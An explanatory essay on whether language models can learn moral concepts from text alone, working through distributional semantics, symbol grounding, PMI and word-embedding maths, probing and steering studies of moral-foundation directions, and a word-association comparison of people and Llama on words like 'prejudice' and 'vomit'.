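# Can language models learn moral concepts from words alone? Co-occurrence, the senses and emotion

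## What does it mean to learn a moral concept from words alone?

Large language models are neural networks that learn to predict the next word in very large quantities of text. They learn to use moral vocabulary fluently, and can define "prejudice", condemn it and identify it in a story. Linguists, psychologists and philosophers were asking about words and symbols decades before such models existed, and whether the models' learning leaves something out is a new form of their question.

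People learn the words "prejudice" and "vomit" in very different ways. "Prejudice" names a social wrong. *Comparing Moral Values in Western English-speaking societies and LLMs with Word Associations* (Xiang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses it as an example of an abstract word, one whose meaning nobody experiences directly through the senses. "Vomit" names something that people see, smell and feel coming. It also carries disgust, which people express in moral judgments too, as when someone calls a betrayal sickening.

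A learner whose only contact with the world is text could know a good deal about vomit, including what causes it, what it looks like, that it smells sour, and that other people in the room step back. It could apparently know even more about prejudice, since most people also learn much of what they know about prejudice from talk and reading. Even so, it may fall short on "prejudice" as well as "vomit". Someone who has lost a flat because of their accent presumably knows something about prejudice that a well-read person does not, and Xiang and colleagues found that a language model's associations differ from people's for both words.

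### Four things that having a concept may involve

The question "Does the model have the concept?" conflates several abilities. One is using the word where a competent speaker would. Another is drawing the right inferences. For example, if a panel turned down an applicant because of her surname, it follows that she has a grievance, that her surname was not evidence of her ability, and that the panel owes her something.

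Recognising instances is harder to test with text. A person can notice prejudice in a meeting where nobody has used the word, from who gets interrupted and who gets the benefit of the doubt. A text-only model can recognise prejudice in a description of that meeting, but the writer has done part of the recognising by choosing to mention the interruptions. The difference is clearer with vomit, which people can recognise by smell.

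Another ability is being moved, which means feeling nausea and wanting to leave the room or, in the case of prejudice, feeling anger and wanting to object. A model that produces the sentence "I find this appalling" has used the word correctly, but that by itself isn't evidence that anything appals it. People can also have some of these abilities without the others. A nurse who stopped minding vomit years ago has lost some of the feeling but kept the other abilities, and nobody would say she no longer has the concept of disgust. Philosophers disagree about whether the same holds for moral concepts.

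Moral concepts can also be divided into a descriptive and an evaluative part. The descriptive part of "prejudice" is roughly a judgement about a person that is based on their group and goes beyond the evidence. The evaluative part is that such a judgement is wrong and counts against whoever makes it. Philosophers call words that both describe and evaluate "thick". "Wrong" is "thin" because it evaluates but describes almost nothing. "Vomit" is mostly descriptive, with a secondary evaluation.

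The evaluative part of a moral concept can mean knowing that people condemn something or condemning it oneself. That people condemn prejudice is a social fact, and it appears in print so often that a text-trained learner could hardly miss it. Condemning prejudice oneself is different, and much closer to being moved. It is easy to mistake a good score on a test of the social fact for evidence that the learner itself condemns prejudice.

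### The company a word keeps

The case for learning meaning from text rests on the distributional hypothesis, the claim that words used in similar contexts have similar meanings. One of its two usual sources is the American linguist Zellig Harris, who defined the distribution of a word in *Distributional Structure* (1954) as the sum of its environments. An environment is the other elements that occur with the word, each in its own position. In his example, "oculist" and "eye-doctor" occur in almost the same sentences, except in odd ones such as a sentence explaining that an oculist is just an eye-doctor with a fancier name. "Lawyer" shares some of their environments, but does not occur in sentences about having had one's eyes examined by the same person for twenty years. Harris concluded that "difference of meaning correlates with difference of distribution". He proposed checking this by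 giving speakers the sentence with the word missing and seeing what they put in.

Comparing the environments of two words shows roughly how far apart they are in meaning, but Harris said outright that a word's environments are not enough to define its meaning fully. He also denied that the structure of a language has to match the structure of experience, pointing out that a person can have a feeling that the available language does not readily express. If he is right, some of what people know about nausea or humiliation may never be written down, however much people write.

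The slogan usually quoted with the hypothesis, "You shall know a word by the company it keeps", comes from the British linguist J. R. Firth. His example in *A Synopsis of Linguistic Theory, 1930-1955* (1957) was the word "ass", which habitually appears in phrases like "you silly ass". Firth called this habitual company collocation and held that it gives only part of a word's meaning. The rest requires what he called the context of situation: the people present, what they say and do, the objects around them, and the effect of the words.

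Firth's slogan, "You shall know a word by the company it keeps", supports a narrower claim than its modern use suggests. Brunila and LaViolette (2022), in *What company do words keep?*, read Firth and Harris closely and concluded that present-day work on word meaning mostly follows Harris, even though it quotes Firth. On Firth's fuller account, the company of "vomit" would include the bucket and the person holding it, which a text-only model can learn about only if someone has written about them.

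### Grounding, and the kinds of it

Grounding is a link between a word and something other than words. Friedrich, Fischer and Raab (2025) recount in *Issues in Grounded Cognition and How to Solve Them* that early theories of grounded cognition looked for that link mainly in perception and movement. This works well for "cup" but badly for "justice", which nobody can see or pick up. Researchers therefore widened the list of experiences that could ground a word to include interoception (sensing the body's inner state), emotion, awareness of one's own thinking (such as recognising that something is true), and contributions from social life. The table illustrates five kinds of grounding with "cup" and "justice". Its entries are possible links, not experimental findings.

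| Kind of grounding | What the word links to | "Vomit" | "Prejudice" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensory | Sight, sound, smell, taste, touch | The sour smell | A slur overheard; no sensation common to all cases |
| Motor | The body's own actions | Retching, bending over | Little, perhaps crossing the street to avoid someone |
| Interoceptive | The body's inner state | Nausea | The tight stomach of someone expecting an insult |
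| Emotional | Feelings | Disgust | Anger or humiliation; contempt in the person who holds it |
| Social | Dealings with other people | Embarrassment at being sick in company | Exclusion, being passed over |

By this list, "prejudice" is a grounded word. It is linked mostly to feelings and social life, and these links differ from one instance of prejudice to the next, which makes them harder to study than a link to the smell of vomit.

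People can also represent concepts partly through language. According to Friedrich and colleagues, the most widely accepted position today is a hybrid one, in which people represent concepts partly by re-activating experience and partly in formats not tied to any particular sense, drawing on one or the other depending on the task. If so, a learner with only text lacks part of what people have, and how much it lacks probably varies from word to word.

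Pavlick (2023), in *Symbols and grounding in large language models*, separates contact with the world from communicative intent, the purpose of affecting what a listener thinks or does. Critics of language models often blur the two. A system with a camera could have contact with the world but no communicative intent. The objection that models have never felt sick is therefore different from the objection that they do not mean anything by what they write, and answering one may not answer the other.

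The classic statement of the difficulty is the symbol grounding problem. Harnad (1990), in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, asked how symbols that a system manipulates purely by their shapes could get their meaning from anything except more meaningless symbols. He compared this to learning Chinese from a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary, where every definition leads only to further definitions. He proposed tying the names of categories to sensory representations and letting other symbols inherit meaning from those. Harnad was criticizing the purely symbolic theory of mind of his day, and he gave neural networks a place in the solution. Language models are neural networks, but they still face the problem because their input consists of words. Friedrich and colleagues illustrate the modern version with an apple. A model can produce the statement that the apple is red because "red" and "apple" occur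 together, but "red" connects only to other words, such as "wine" and "sunrise". Whether a concept needs a link to something beyond words is disputed, and Pavlick regards the question as open.

### Where "alone" stops being true

The systems that people talk to have usually learned from more than text prediction. Training first produces a base model, which only predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word). Developers then usually train it further on example answers to instructions. They also adjust it towards answers that human raters prefer, which is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. The result is an instruction-tuned model. Many developers also train on images or sound, which makes the model multimodal. Strictly, only a base model trained on nothing but text has learned "from words alone".

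The later stages affect different parts of a moral concept. A rater who gives a bigoted answer a low score is evaluating it, so human feedback bears most directly on the evaluative part of "prejudice". Feedback doesn't supply the smell or nausea associated with "vomit". Images could supply some of the sensory part of that concept, but only what a camera can record.

Much of the evidence comes from models with these additions. Xiang and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a Meta model trained on more than 15 trillion tokens and then tuned with human feedback. If its associations are bland or abstract, the cause might be its lack of a body or the human raters' preference for polite, general answers. Comparisons between models have a similar weakness. In *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2023) compared GPT-3.5, trained on text, with GPT-4, which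 was also trained on images. They acknowledged that OpenAI had published little about how else the two models differed.

Even a pure base model learns from words that people with bodies wrote. Its training text includes accounts of food poisoning and racist landlords because people lived through them. The text also represents some groups of people more than others. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) cites work suggesting that mostly English training text can tilt models towards the values of Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies.

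### Sorting moral words

Researchers need categories to compare moral content across thousands of words, and most of the studies on language models take theirs from Moral Foundations Theory. An early statement of the theory is a 2004 essay by the psychologists Jonathan Haidt and Craig Joseph, who argued that innately prepared intuitions give rise to virtues that vary between cultures. The standard version has five foundations: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity (also called purity). Its proponents later added liberty.

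The Moral Foundations Dictionary assigns words to the virtue or vice side of each foundation. The examples in *Secret Keepers* (2024) include "compassion" and "harm" for care, "justice" and "cheat" for fairness, "allegiance" and "treason" for loyalty, "respect" and "disobey" for authority, and "sacred" and "defiled" for purity. In the version that Xiang and colleagues used, a word scores 1 on a foundation if it names a virtue, −1 if it names a vice and 0 if it is unrelated. "Prejudice" belongs with the vices of fairness, and "vomit" is closest to purity, the foundation most closely tied to disgust.

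These categories are disputed. Recent work by Mohammad Atari and colleagues proposes splitting fairness into equality (roughly, equal shares) and proportionality (roughly, shares that match what each person put in), and Xiang and colleagues acknowledge that the exact definitions are still being researched. The scores can be useful for sorting words even if the mind does not have five separate moral faculties. But a score of −1 records very little about what is wrong with prejudice.

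### Three ways of measuring

Asking a model directly about its morals works poorly. Moral questionnaires have leaked into training data, and a question such as whether hurting a defenceless animal is among the worst things a person can do makes the expected answer almost obvious. Researchers therefore use less direct measures from psychology. All of these give the model words and record words or numbers in return, so they mainly test use and inference and provide only indirect evidence about recognition and feeling.

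Word association norms record the first words that people give in reply to a cue. Xiang and colleagues took their human data from the English Small World of Words collection, which contains replies from about 90,000 native speakers to more than 12,000 cues. A hundred people saw each cue, and each gave up to three replies. The researchers gave the model the same instructions and repeated each cue a hundred times. Associations measure what comes to mind readily, which is only part of what a person knows. Someone who answers "vomit" with "hangover", for example, still remembers the smell.

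In property generation, people list the features, situations or other ideas that a word brings to mind. The task is slower and more deliberate, and it shows what people think is worth mentioning. They leave out much that is too obvious to say.

Rating norms are average human scores on fixed scales. Xu and colleagues used two large collections. For the Lancaster norms, people rated how strongly they experience a concept through each of six senses (touch, hearing, smell, taste, sight and interoception) and through actions of five parts of the body, such as the hand and arm or the mouth and throat. The Glasgow norms include valence, arousal (how exciting or calming something is), concreteness and imageability (how easy it is to imagine). A model can score well on all of these by predicting what people would say. A text-only model that correctly gives vomit a high rating for smell shows knowledge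 *about* the experience, which it can have without ever smelling anything.

A valence score doesn't distinguish moral badness from unpleasantness. The Glasgow definition of valence covers value or worth, including whether people consider a thing good or bad, but researchers often read the scores as pleasant or unpleasant. "Vomit" and "prejudice" could both score near the bottom of the scale, "vomit" because it is foul and "prejudice" because it is unjust.

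## How do word statistics come to carry moral content?

Harris and Firth wrote about the company words keep, but they could count little of it. Counting takes a large body of text, a computer, and a rule for deciding when two words appear together more often than they would by chance. A standard rule is pointwise mutual information, or PMI. In *Word Association Norms, Mutual Information, and Lexicography*, Church and Hanks (1989) proposed using PMI to estimate word associations instead of asking people for them. Perhaps the most influential association norms of the time covered 200 words and had taken a few thousand volunteers. Church and Hanks hoped to use newswire text to get estimates for tens of thousands of words.

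### Counting the company

The formula is:

PMI(x, y) = log₂ [ p(x, y) / ( p(x) p(y) ) ]

Here p(x) is the probability that a short stretch of text contains the word x, p(y) is the same probability for y, and p(x, y) is the probability that it contains both. If the two words occurred independently, p(x, y) would equal p(x) times p(y), so the ratio would be 1 and its logarithm 0. Each additional point of PMI means that the words appear together twice as often, relative to chance.

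In an invented body of text cut into 1,000,000 windows of a few words each, "prejudice" occurs in 200 windows and "racism" in 500. By chance alone, they would appear together in an average of 200 × 500 / 1,000,000 = 0.1 windows, which probably means none. If they actually share 50, that is 500 times the chance figure, and log₂ 500 is about 9.0.

| Word paired with "prejudice" | Windows containing it | Shared windows | Shared windows expected by chance | PMI |
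|---|---|---|---|---|
| "racism" | 500 | 50 | 0.1 | 9.0 |
| "table" | 2,000 | 1 | 0.4 | 1.3 |

The 1.3 for "table" is unreliable because it rests on a single shared window. A second would raise it to 2.3, and with none it would be the logarithm of zero, which is minus infinity. For this reason Church and Hanks ignored pairs that occurred together five times or fewer. As a rough rule, they found that pairs scoring above 3 tended to be interesting. In their newswire text, "doctors" and "nurses" scored 10.7, while "doctor" and "with" scored 0.96.

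Repeating the calculation for every word in the vocabulary gives "prejudice" a long row of scores. The high-scoring words would probably include "bigotry", "discrimination" and "victims", which together convey much of the descriptive part of the concept. The scores would also reflect some of the evaluative part. People who write about prejudice mostly disapprove of it, so the word should appear near "ugly" and "ignorant" more often than chance predicts. The counts would therefore reflect people's disapproval without anyone having labelled prejudice as wrong.

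The row would also contain some oddities. "Pride" would score high because of Jane Austen's *Pride and Prejudice*, and "dismissed" because courts dismiss claims "without prejudice". A PMI score also doesn't record how two words are related. Racism is a kind of prejudice, victims are the people it harms, and tolerance is roughly its opposite, but all three words could have the same score.

It is harder to detect what people leave out of their writing than what they include. Church and Hanks could rarely tell whether two words occurred together *less* often than chance, because most pairs would almost never occur together by chance anyway. So if writers seldom describe what being humiliated feels like, we can't tell from the counts that anything is missing.

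### From counts to vectors

A full table of such scores is unwieldy. *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization* (Levy and Goldberg, 2014) used a vocabulary of 189,533 words from English Wikipedia. A table with a row and a column for each word would have almost 36 billion cells, most of them for pairs of words that never occur together. Word vectors compress the table by giving each word a list of perhaps a few hundred numbers, which can be treated as the word's position in a space with that many dimensions.

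The skip-gram method, which the word2vec software made popular, learns the vectors without building the table. It gives each word one vector for when it is the word in focus and another for when it is a neighbour, and all of these start out random. As the program goes through the text, it adjusts the two vectors for each real pair of neighbours to raise their dot product (found by multiplying the two lists number by number and adding the results). It also draws k random words from the vocabulary, pairs them with the word in focus, and lowers those dot products. After enough text, the dot product indicates how likely a pair is to be real rather than random.

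Levy and Goldberg worked out the value that training moves the dot product toward. We can illustrate their result with the invented counts by treating them as counts of pairs and setting k to 5. "Prejudice" and "racism" occur together 50 times. The random draws would produce the same pair about 5 × 0.1 = 0.5 times, so the odds that an example of this pair is real are 100 to 1. The corresponding dot product is the natural logarithm of 100, about 4.6. For "table" there is 1 real pair against 5 × 0.4 = 2 random ones, which gives odds of 1 to 2 and a dot product of about −0.7. In general, the best value is PMI(x, y) − log k, with natural logarithms throughout. The neural method was therefore approximating the same scores that Church and Hanks had calculated by counting, although it had appeared to be doing something new.

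Levy and Goldberg's derivation assumes vectors long enough to fit every cell of the table separately. *Word Embedding Algorithms as Generalized Low Rank Models and their Canonical Form* (2019) reached the same result without that assumption. In practice the vectors are much shorter, so some cells come out wrong, and training allows larger errors on rare pairs than on frequent ones. The vectors should still capture the link between "prejudice" and "racism", but they are more likely to blur rarer associations, such as those in writing about being mocked for an accent.

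Compression also changes what we can compare. PMI is high for words that appear together, whereas two vectors tend to be similar when their words have the same neighbours, even if the words themselves never appear together. Levy and Goldberg call this tendency intuitive but say they know of no formal proof of it. "Prejudice" and "bigotry" may seldom appear in the same window, since a writer usually picks one or the other, but they have similar neighbours, like Harris's "oculist" and "eye-doctor". Unfortunately, so do opposites. "Fair" and "unfair" both appear near "trial", "wages" and "treatment", so their vectors may lie close together, even though the difference between them is among the most important in moral judgement.

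### What next-word prediction adds

Consider two sentences:

- The landlord insulted the tenant over an accent.
- The tenant insulted the landlord over an accent.

"The man robbed the woman" and "The woman robbed the man" contain the same words, but the wrongdoer in one is the victim in the other. A method that only counts which words share a window treats the two sentences as identical, and adding up their skip-gram vectors gives the same total for both.

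Counting methods can take some account of word order. Church and Hanks, for example, found "doctors" before "nurses" 81 times and after it 10 times in 36 million words of newswire. Recording that "landlord" comes before "tenant" would distinguish the two sentences above. But it would fail on "It was the tenant that the landlord insulted", where the tenant comes first and the landlord is still to blame. A system has to work out the grammar of the whole sentence to get this right.

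Negation causes a similar problem. "The panel showed prejudice" and "The panel showed no prejudice" differ only by "no", which reverses the accusation. PMI gives very common words little weight. A word that occurs in a tenth of all windows cannot score above log₂ 10, or about 3.3, with any other word, even if it appears in every window that contains the other word.

A language model calculates a probability for every possible next token, given all the tokens before it, in order. Suppose one of the landlord sentences is followed by "The person who owes an apology is the". To predict well, the model must give a high probability to "landlord" after one version and to "tenant" after the other. Training text is full of passages where the next words depend on who did what, or on whether it happened at all, so a model that keeps track of these things will predict better. Training therefore pushes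 models toward tracking them, though it doesn't guarantee that any particular model gets every sentence right.

*Correspondence Analysis and PMI-Based Word Embeddings* (2024) distinguishes static methods such as skip-gram, which give each word a single vector, from contextual models, in which a word usually has more than one. A static method uses the same vector for "prejudice" whether the word appears in Austen, in a court ruling or in a sentence about a landlord. A contextual model can give the word a different vector in each sentence, depending on the words around it.

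Is this still co-occurrence? In the narrow sense of how often two words appear near each other, it isn't. Yet the mathematics is closer to PMI than it looks. In the invented text "racism" appears in 1 window in 2,000 overall, but in 1 in 4 of the windows that contain "prejudice". That is a 500-fold rise, which is the same 9.0 again. Rearranging the formula gives:

p(word | context) = p(word) × 2^PMI(word, context)

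A perfect next-word predictor would therefore have learned the PMI between each word and the entire preceding passage. Unlike the PMI between two words, this can't be estimated by counting, because almost no long passage occurs twice. The network has to work out how the parts of a new passage affect what comes next, which requires it to take account of grammar, negation and roles. Harris would probably have recognised the result as distributional, since his definition of an environment included the position of each element.

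So only some objections to word counts also apply to language models. A table of word pairs cannot distinguish the landlord from the tenant, but that is no reason to think that a language model can't. The objection that all the evidence is text applies to both.

### The moral direction in BERT

If vectors carry moral content, we should be able to find it there. Schramowski, Turan and colleagues (2021) made an early attempt with a contextual model in *Large Pre-trained Language Models Contain Human-like Biases*. They used BERT, which learns by filling in blanked-out words from the text on both sides. They asked whether the space of BERT's sentence vectors contains a direction that runs from things one should not do to things one should, much as a map has a direction from south to north.

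The researchers began with verbs for actions that an earlier study had identified as positive, neutral or negative, such as "love", "help", "steal" and "lie". They put each verb into several templates to make questions such as "Should I lie?", and turned the questions into vectors with SBERT, a version of BERT adapted to represent whole sentences. They then used principal component analysis to find the direction along which the vectors were most spread out, and called it the moral direction. They scored new phrases by measuring how far along this direction their vectors lay, and scaled the scores so that "killing people" scored −1.

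For comparison, 29 students and 234 online participants answered yes or no to the same questions. The table gives some of the results, with the human answers also on a scale from −1 (everyone said no) to 1 (everyone said yes).

| Phrase | BERT's score | Students | Online participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Killing people | −1.0 | −1.0 | −0.8 |
| Killing time | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Helping | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
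| Helping a thief | −0.2 | −0.7 | −0.6 |
| Helping old people | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Eating meat | −0.6 | 0.0 | 0.8 |

Across all questions, the scores correlated with the students' answers at 0.78 and with the online participants' at 0.79, where 1 would be perfect agreement. "Killing time" shows that the score depends on more than the verb, although even a table of pairs could capture that "killing" next to "time" is harmless. A harder test used 966 pairs of statements, such as one about shooting at a paper target and one about shooting at a person. The direction identified the more acceptable statement 84% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

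The results depended on the choice of verbs. With the verbs Schramowski and colleagues selected, the moral direction accounted for about 26% of the variation among the vectors. When they chose verbs at random, the leading direction accounted for about 15% and correlated with human answers moderately or not at all. BERT's vectors do contain a direction that correlates with moral approval, but the researchers found it by starting from actions they already knew to be good or bad. They also denied that their results showed an ability to understand morality.

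Moral content may also be hard to separate from emotional content in word statistics, because "love" and "help" are pleasant as well as good, and "steal" and "kill" are unpleasant as well as bad. *Do Large GPT Models Discover Moral Dimensions in Language Representations?* (Fitz, 2023) found that fair and unfair sentences separate along a "fairness" axis in vectors based on OpenAI's GPT-3.5. One component of the axis was the difference between "it was joyous" and "it was sad". An axis built this way could separate fair from unfair sentences partly because unfairness makes people miserable.

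### Probing base models for moral foundations

Later research went beyond a single dimension from bad to good. A model that has learned several distinct moral concepts should represent cheating and betrayal differently. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, looked for such differences in three base models from the research institute Ai2. Because they are base models, they come close to having learned from words alone.

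Reblitz-Richardson used linear probes. When a model processes a sentence, each layer produces a vector, which has 2,048 numbers in the two smaller models. A probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results, and classifies the sentence by whether the total is high or low. The weights form a direction in the space of these vectors. Reblitz-Richardson trained one probe for each of the six moral foundations, counting liberty, to separate sentences about that foundation from neutral sentences of similar length, structure and topic. Each foundation had 40 pairs of sentences, 32 for training and 8 for testing.

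All six probes were perfect or nearly so, but each was tested on only 16 sentences, and a probe with a true accuracy of about 80% could still get all 16 right by luck. Reblitz-Richardson rests the argument on the angles between the six directions instead. If the model had only one general detector for moral content, the six directions would nearly coincide, and the cosines of the angles between them would be close to 1. If it treated the foundations as unrelated, the directions would be at right angles, with cosines of 0. In the smallest model the average cosine was 0.26, an angle of about 75 degrees, so the directions are mostly distinct but partly aligned. Six probes built the same way for non-moral concepts (sentiment, register, grammaticality, tense, number and topic) had an average cosine of 0.013.

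The clearest evidence that the structure comes from training on text is how the smallest model changed during training. Ai2 published copies of it from early stages. Before any training, the probes scored 51%, which is chance, and the average cosine was 0.06. After 5,000 steps, the probes scored 97% and the average cosine was 0.34, though it later fell to 0.29. The sentences and the probing method stayed the same, so these differences came from changes in the model, which was trained only on text.

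It is less certain how much structure this amounts to. The probes did almost as well at the first layer, where the network has done little to combine words, as at later ones. Much of what they detect may therefore be vocabulary, which a PMI table also captures. A stricter test would use pairs like the landlord and the tenant, which keep the same words but change who did wrong.

The comparison with non-moral concepts is also a weaker test than it appears from the numbers. Tense and topic have no obvious connection, so one wouldn't expect their directions to align. But the six kinds of wrongdoing have more in common than being moral matters, since they all involve people in conflict and usually upset somebody. One of the non-moral probes was for sentiment, but a single probe cannot show whether six emotional but non-moral topics (such as bereavement, illness or a lost match) would align as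 much as the moral ones. Reblitz-Richardson names this as the main control still missing, and claims only that the common component is moral by comparison with the six concepts tested.

The models' vectors for moral sentences also do not seem to group by foundation. Reblitz-Richardson used an algorithm to group the vectors without the foundation labels, then compared the groups with the foundations. Their agreement, measured by adjusted mutual information, was 0.03 at best, where 1 is a perfect match and about 0 is no better than chance. As with BERT's randomly chosen verbs, a researcher who already knows what to look for can find the moral categories, but they are not the main way the vectors differ. Moral Foundations Theory also predicts that care, fairness and liberty form one family and loyalty, authority and sanctity another. There was no sign of these families, but with only six foundations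 the test could not have reached the usual threshold of statistical significance whatever the data.

The sentences are another weak point. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, wrote them from hand-written examples, and its sentences about, say, betrayal may be tidier than what people write. Reblitz-Richardson repeated part of the analysis with 30 short scenarios from a published psychological collection. The new directions were again similar to one another, but their cosines with the original directions for the same foundations were only 0.07 to 0.21. That is little agreement for directions meant to represent the same concept, though having only five scenarios per foundation may be part of the reason. All three models tested are also small, with about 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, and come from one developer.

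*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* addresses some of these limitations. It covers 14 models from four families, with up to 70 billion parameters, in matched base and instruction-tuned versions. The researchers calculated a direction for each of the five original foundations from short scenarios, most of which a language model wrote and people checked. They then tested the directions on messier text, using Reddit posts that people had labelled by foundation. They also compared moral content with breaches of convention, which are a better control than neutral text because they too involve someone breaking a rule.

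In all seven base models, all five directions separated the moral posts from the baseline, though often only slightly. The paper's lower bound on the AUC is just over 0.55, meaning that a randomly chosen moral item would outrank a randomly chosen baseline item about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Separation was strongest for sanctity in one of the Qwen models and generally weakest for loyalty. The modest scores on Reddit posts are compatible with the near-perfect scores on matched sentences, since real posts are long, sarcastic and about several things at once. The Reddit scores are probably the better guide to how cleanly base models separate the foundations in ordinary writing.

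Instruction tuning changed these directions, which the models already had. It sharpened the direction for care in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and for sanctity in Mistral's model, and weakened the directions for all five foundations in the smallest Qwen model. Human raters therefore seem to adjust moral distinctions that a model has already learned from text.

### Readable information and used information

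A probe shows that researchers can extract information from a model's activity, but not that the model uses it. A vector of 2,048 numbers may carry traces of many things that have no effect on the next word.

To test whether models use these directions, *Tracing Moral Foundations* applied a method called steering, which added a foundation's direction to a model's internal activity while it answered a moral questionnaire. Adding the care direction raised the scores on care, and subtracting it lowered them. In 68 of the 70 combinations of model and foundation, the answers shifted roughly in proportion to the amount added or subtracted. The directions therefore connect to something that affects what the model writes.

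Pushing a model along a direction provides better evidence than a probe alone, but the model might not rely on that direction when it isn't pushed. The effect was also measured with a questionnaire whose items are full of the vocabulary of the moral foundations. A direction that simply made words about suffering and compassion more prominent could raise a care score without changing how the model reasons about a case.

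Reblitz-Richardson also tried removing directions, and found that removing the direction for one moral foundation mainly disturbed the text the model produced about that foundation. But Reblitz-Richardson did not compare this with removing a random direction, and adding a direction had its largest effects at strengths far beyond the model's normal activity, so the paper presents these checks as preliminary. A more convincing experiment would remove the fairness direction and, separately, a random one, and compare the model's answers about who owes whom an apology.

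## What do word associations show about "prejudice" and "vomit"?

Word associations show which words a person or model gives first when nobody has asked a moral question. Xiang and colleagues compared people's associations with those of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and concluded that people draw on sensory and emotional experience, whereas the model draws on abstract links between words. Their data show a difference for both "prejudice" and "vomit", but the support for their explanation is weaker, because word counts would predict some of the replies that only people gave.

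### The same game for people and a model

Xiang and colleagues gave Llama the same instructions and the same 12,000 or so cues that people had answered in the Small World of Words project. They ran each cue a hundred times, to match the hundred people who had answered it. The runs are only informative if they differ, and how much they differ depends on the temperature, a setting that controls how often a model picks less likely words. At a temperature of 1, the model picks words in proportion to the probabilities it has calculated. Higher temperatures narrow the gaps between those probabilities, so that at 2.1 a word four times as probable as another comes up only about twice as often. The researchers tried a range of temperatures on 400 cues and chose 2.1, which brought the variety and consistency of the replies closest to people's. Even so, the model's replies produced only about half as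 many links between words as people's did (502,174 against 963,043).

The model's replies overlap a good deal with people's. For 279 moral cues, the model's most frequent reply was almost always one that people had also given, and so were nearly 80% of its ten most frequent replies. The nearest neighbours of each cue in word2vec, whose vectors come from plain co-occurrence, matched people's replies noticeably less often.

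### From replies to moral scores

Replies don't come with moral scores, so Ramezani and Xu (2024), in *Moral association graph*, scored each cue by the share of its replies that appear in a dictionary of moral words. If people gave 300 replies to "cigarette" and 30 were words such as "disgusting", the score would be 0.1. These scores predicted how strongly people in the World Values Survey, an international opinion survey, treat issues such as abortion as moral ones. They consistently predicted this better than every language model in the comparison except GPT-4.

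Ramezani and Xu also tried replacing the moral words with emotion words, and tested both lists on Reddit posts that people had labelled as moral or not. The moral list's scores correlated with the labels at 0.475, and the emotion list's at 0.256. The moral content of associations is therefore probably more than just emotion, although the emotion list was also much shorter (626 words against 1,705) and would have missed more for that reason alone.

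Counting direct replies misses longer connections, such as the one from "mother" through "birth" to "life". Xiang and colleagues therefore joined all the cues and replies into one network for people and another for the model, and let moral scores spread through each. They started from 626 seed words, the cues that also appear in the Moral Foundations Dictionary. Each seed starts with its dictionary scores on the five foundations, and every other word starts at 0. The scores spread by repeated use of this rule:

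F(t+1) = αSF(t) + (1−α)F(0)

F(t) is the table of scores after t steps, and F(0) holds the starting scores. S holds the strength of each link, divided by the square root of the product of the two words' total link strengths. This division keeps words with many links from dominating the scores. At each step, a word's new score is α times what it receives from its neighbours, plus (1 − α) times its own starting score. A larger α spreads scores further from the seeds.

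Suppose the network is a chain of three words, "disgusting", "vomit" and "hospital", with equally strong links. Only "disgusting" is a seed, with a score of −1 for sanctity. The end words have one link each and "vomit" has two, so each link has a strength in S of 1/√(1 × 2), or about 0.71. At α = 0.75, the first step gives "vomit" a score of 0.75 × 0.71 × (−1) = −0.53 and "disgusting" a score of 0.25 × (−1) = −0.25. The scores then rise and fall until they settle.

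| | "Disgusting" | "Vomit" | "Hospital" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| After one step, α = 0.75 | −0.25 | −0.53 | 0 |
| After two steps, α = 0.75 | −0.53 | −0.13 | −0.28 |
| Final scores, α = 0.75 | −0.41 | −0.30 | −0.16 |
| Final scores, α = 0.9 | −0.31 | −0.33 | −0.21 |

"Hospital" gets a negative score for sanctity, although there is nothing degrading about a hospital, because the method can't distinguish bad things from things that people merely associate with them. At α = 0.9, "vomit" scores lower than "disgusting", the only word that began with a negative score, because "vomit" has two neighbours passing scores to it. Well-connected words therefore tend to get more extreme scores, whatever people think of them.

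It is unclear which α Xiang and colleagues used for which network. Their main text gives 0.75 for people's network and 0.9 for the model's. They say the model's network needs the higher value because it has fewer links, which makes it harder for scores to spread. An appendix swaps the two values, which would contradict that explanation. They report that the results changed little until α passed a threshold, so the discrepancy may not affect the scores much.

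### A benchmark made from news

Xiang and colleagues checked the spread scores against the extended Moral Foundations Dictionary, which gives graded moral scores to 3,270 words. They used a rank correlation, which is 1 when two lists put words in the same order and about 0 when the orders are unrelated. Across all five foundations, the correlation was 0.28 for people's network and 0.29 for the model's, both low and with a negligible difference between them. The model's network did better on sanctity (0.44 against 0.39) and authority (0.25 against 0.19), while people's network did better only on care, by 0.01.

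The result for sanctity is odd if the model lacks the bodily side of disgust. Xiang and colleagues suggest that the dictionary and Llama are both based heavily on text, whereas people's associations reflect a wider range of experience. They did not test this assumption, but the way the dictionary was made supports it. According to Ramezani and Xu, people annotated 2,995 news articles, and a word's score is the likelihood that it appears where an article expresses a particular moral foundation. Because the scores come from how words are used in news articles, agreement with the dictionary is poor evidence about whether Llama's or people's associations are closer to human moral feeling.

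Spreading scores through the network worked better overall than counting direct replies on the same human data (0.28 against 0.20). Ramezani and Xu reported 0.30 for authority and 0.21 for loyalty, but Xiang and colleagues swap the two figures, apparently by mistake. With the original figures, spreading does better on every foundation except authority, where it does much worse (0.19 against 0.30).

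### The most negative words

To rank the words, Xiang and colleagues added up each word's scores on the five foundations and rescaled the totals to make the two networks comparable. These are the ten most negative words in each:

| Rank | People | Model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | disgusting (−28) | betrayal (−43) |
| 2 | traitor (−27) | prejudice (−38) |
| 3 | vomit (−27) | cheating (−37) |
| 4 | hurt (−26) | disgusting (−36) |
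| 5 | dirty (−26) | discrimination (−33) |
| 6 | pain (−25) | dishonest (−32) |
| 7 | bad (−25) | deception (−31) |
| 8 | thief (−24) | dishonesty (−30) |
| 9 | gross (−24) | racism (−30) |
| 10 | sick (−24) | infidelity (−28) |

Seven of people's ten words are about bodies, pain or disgust. The model's list has only one such word, "disgusting", and the rest are social wrongs, mostly kinds of dishonesty or unfairness. This is the most striking contrast in the study, and it is what we would expect if people learn about badness partly through their bodies.

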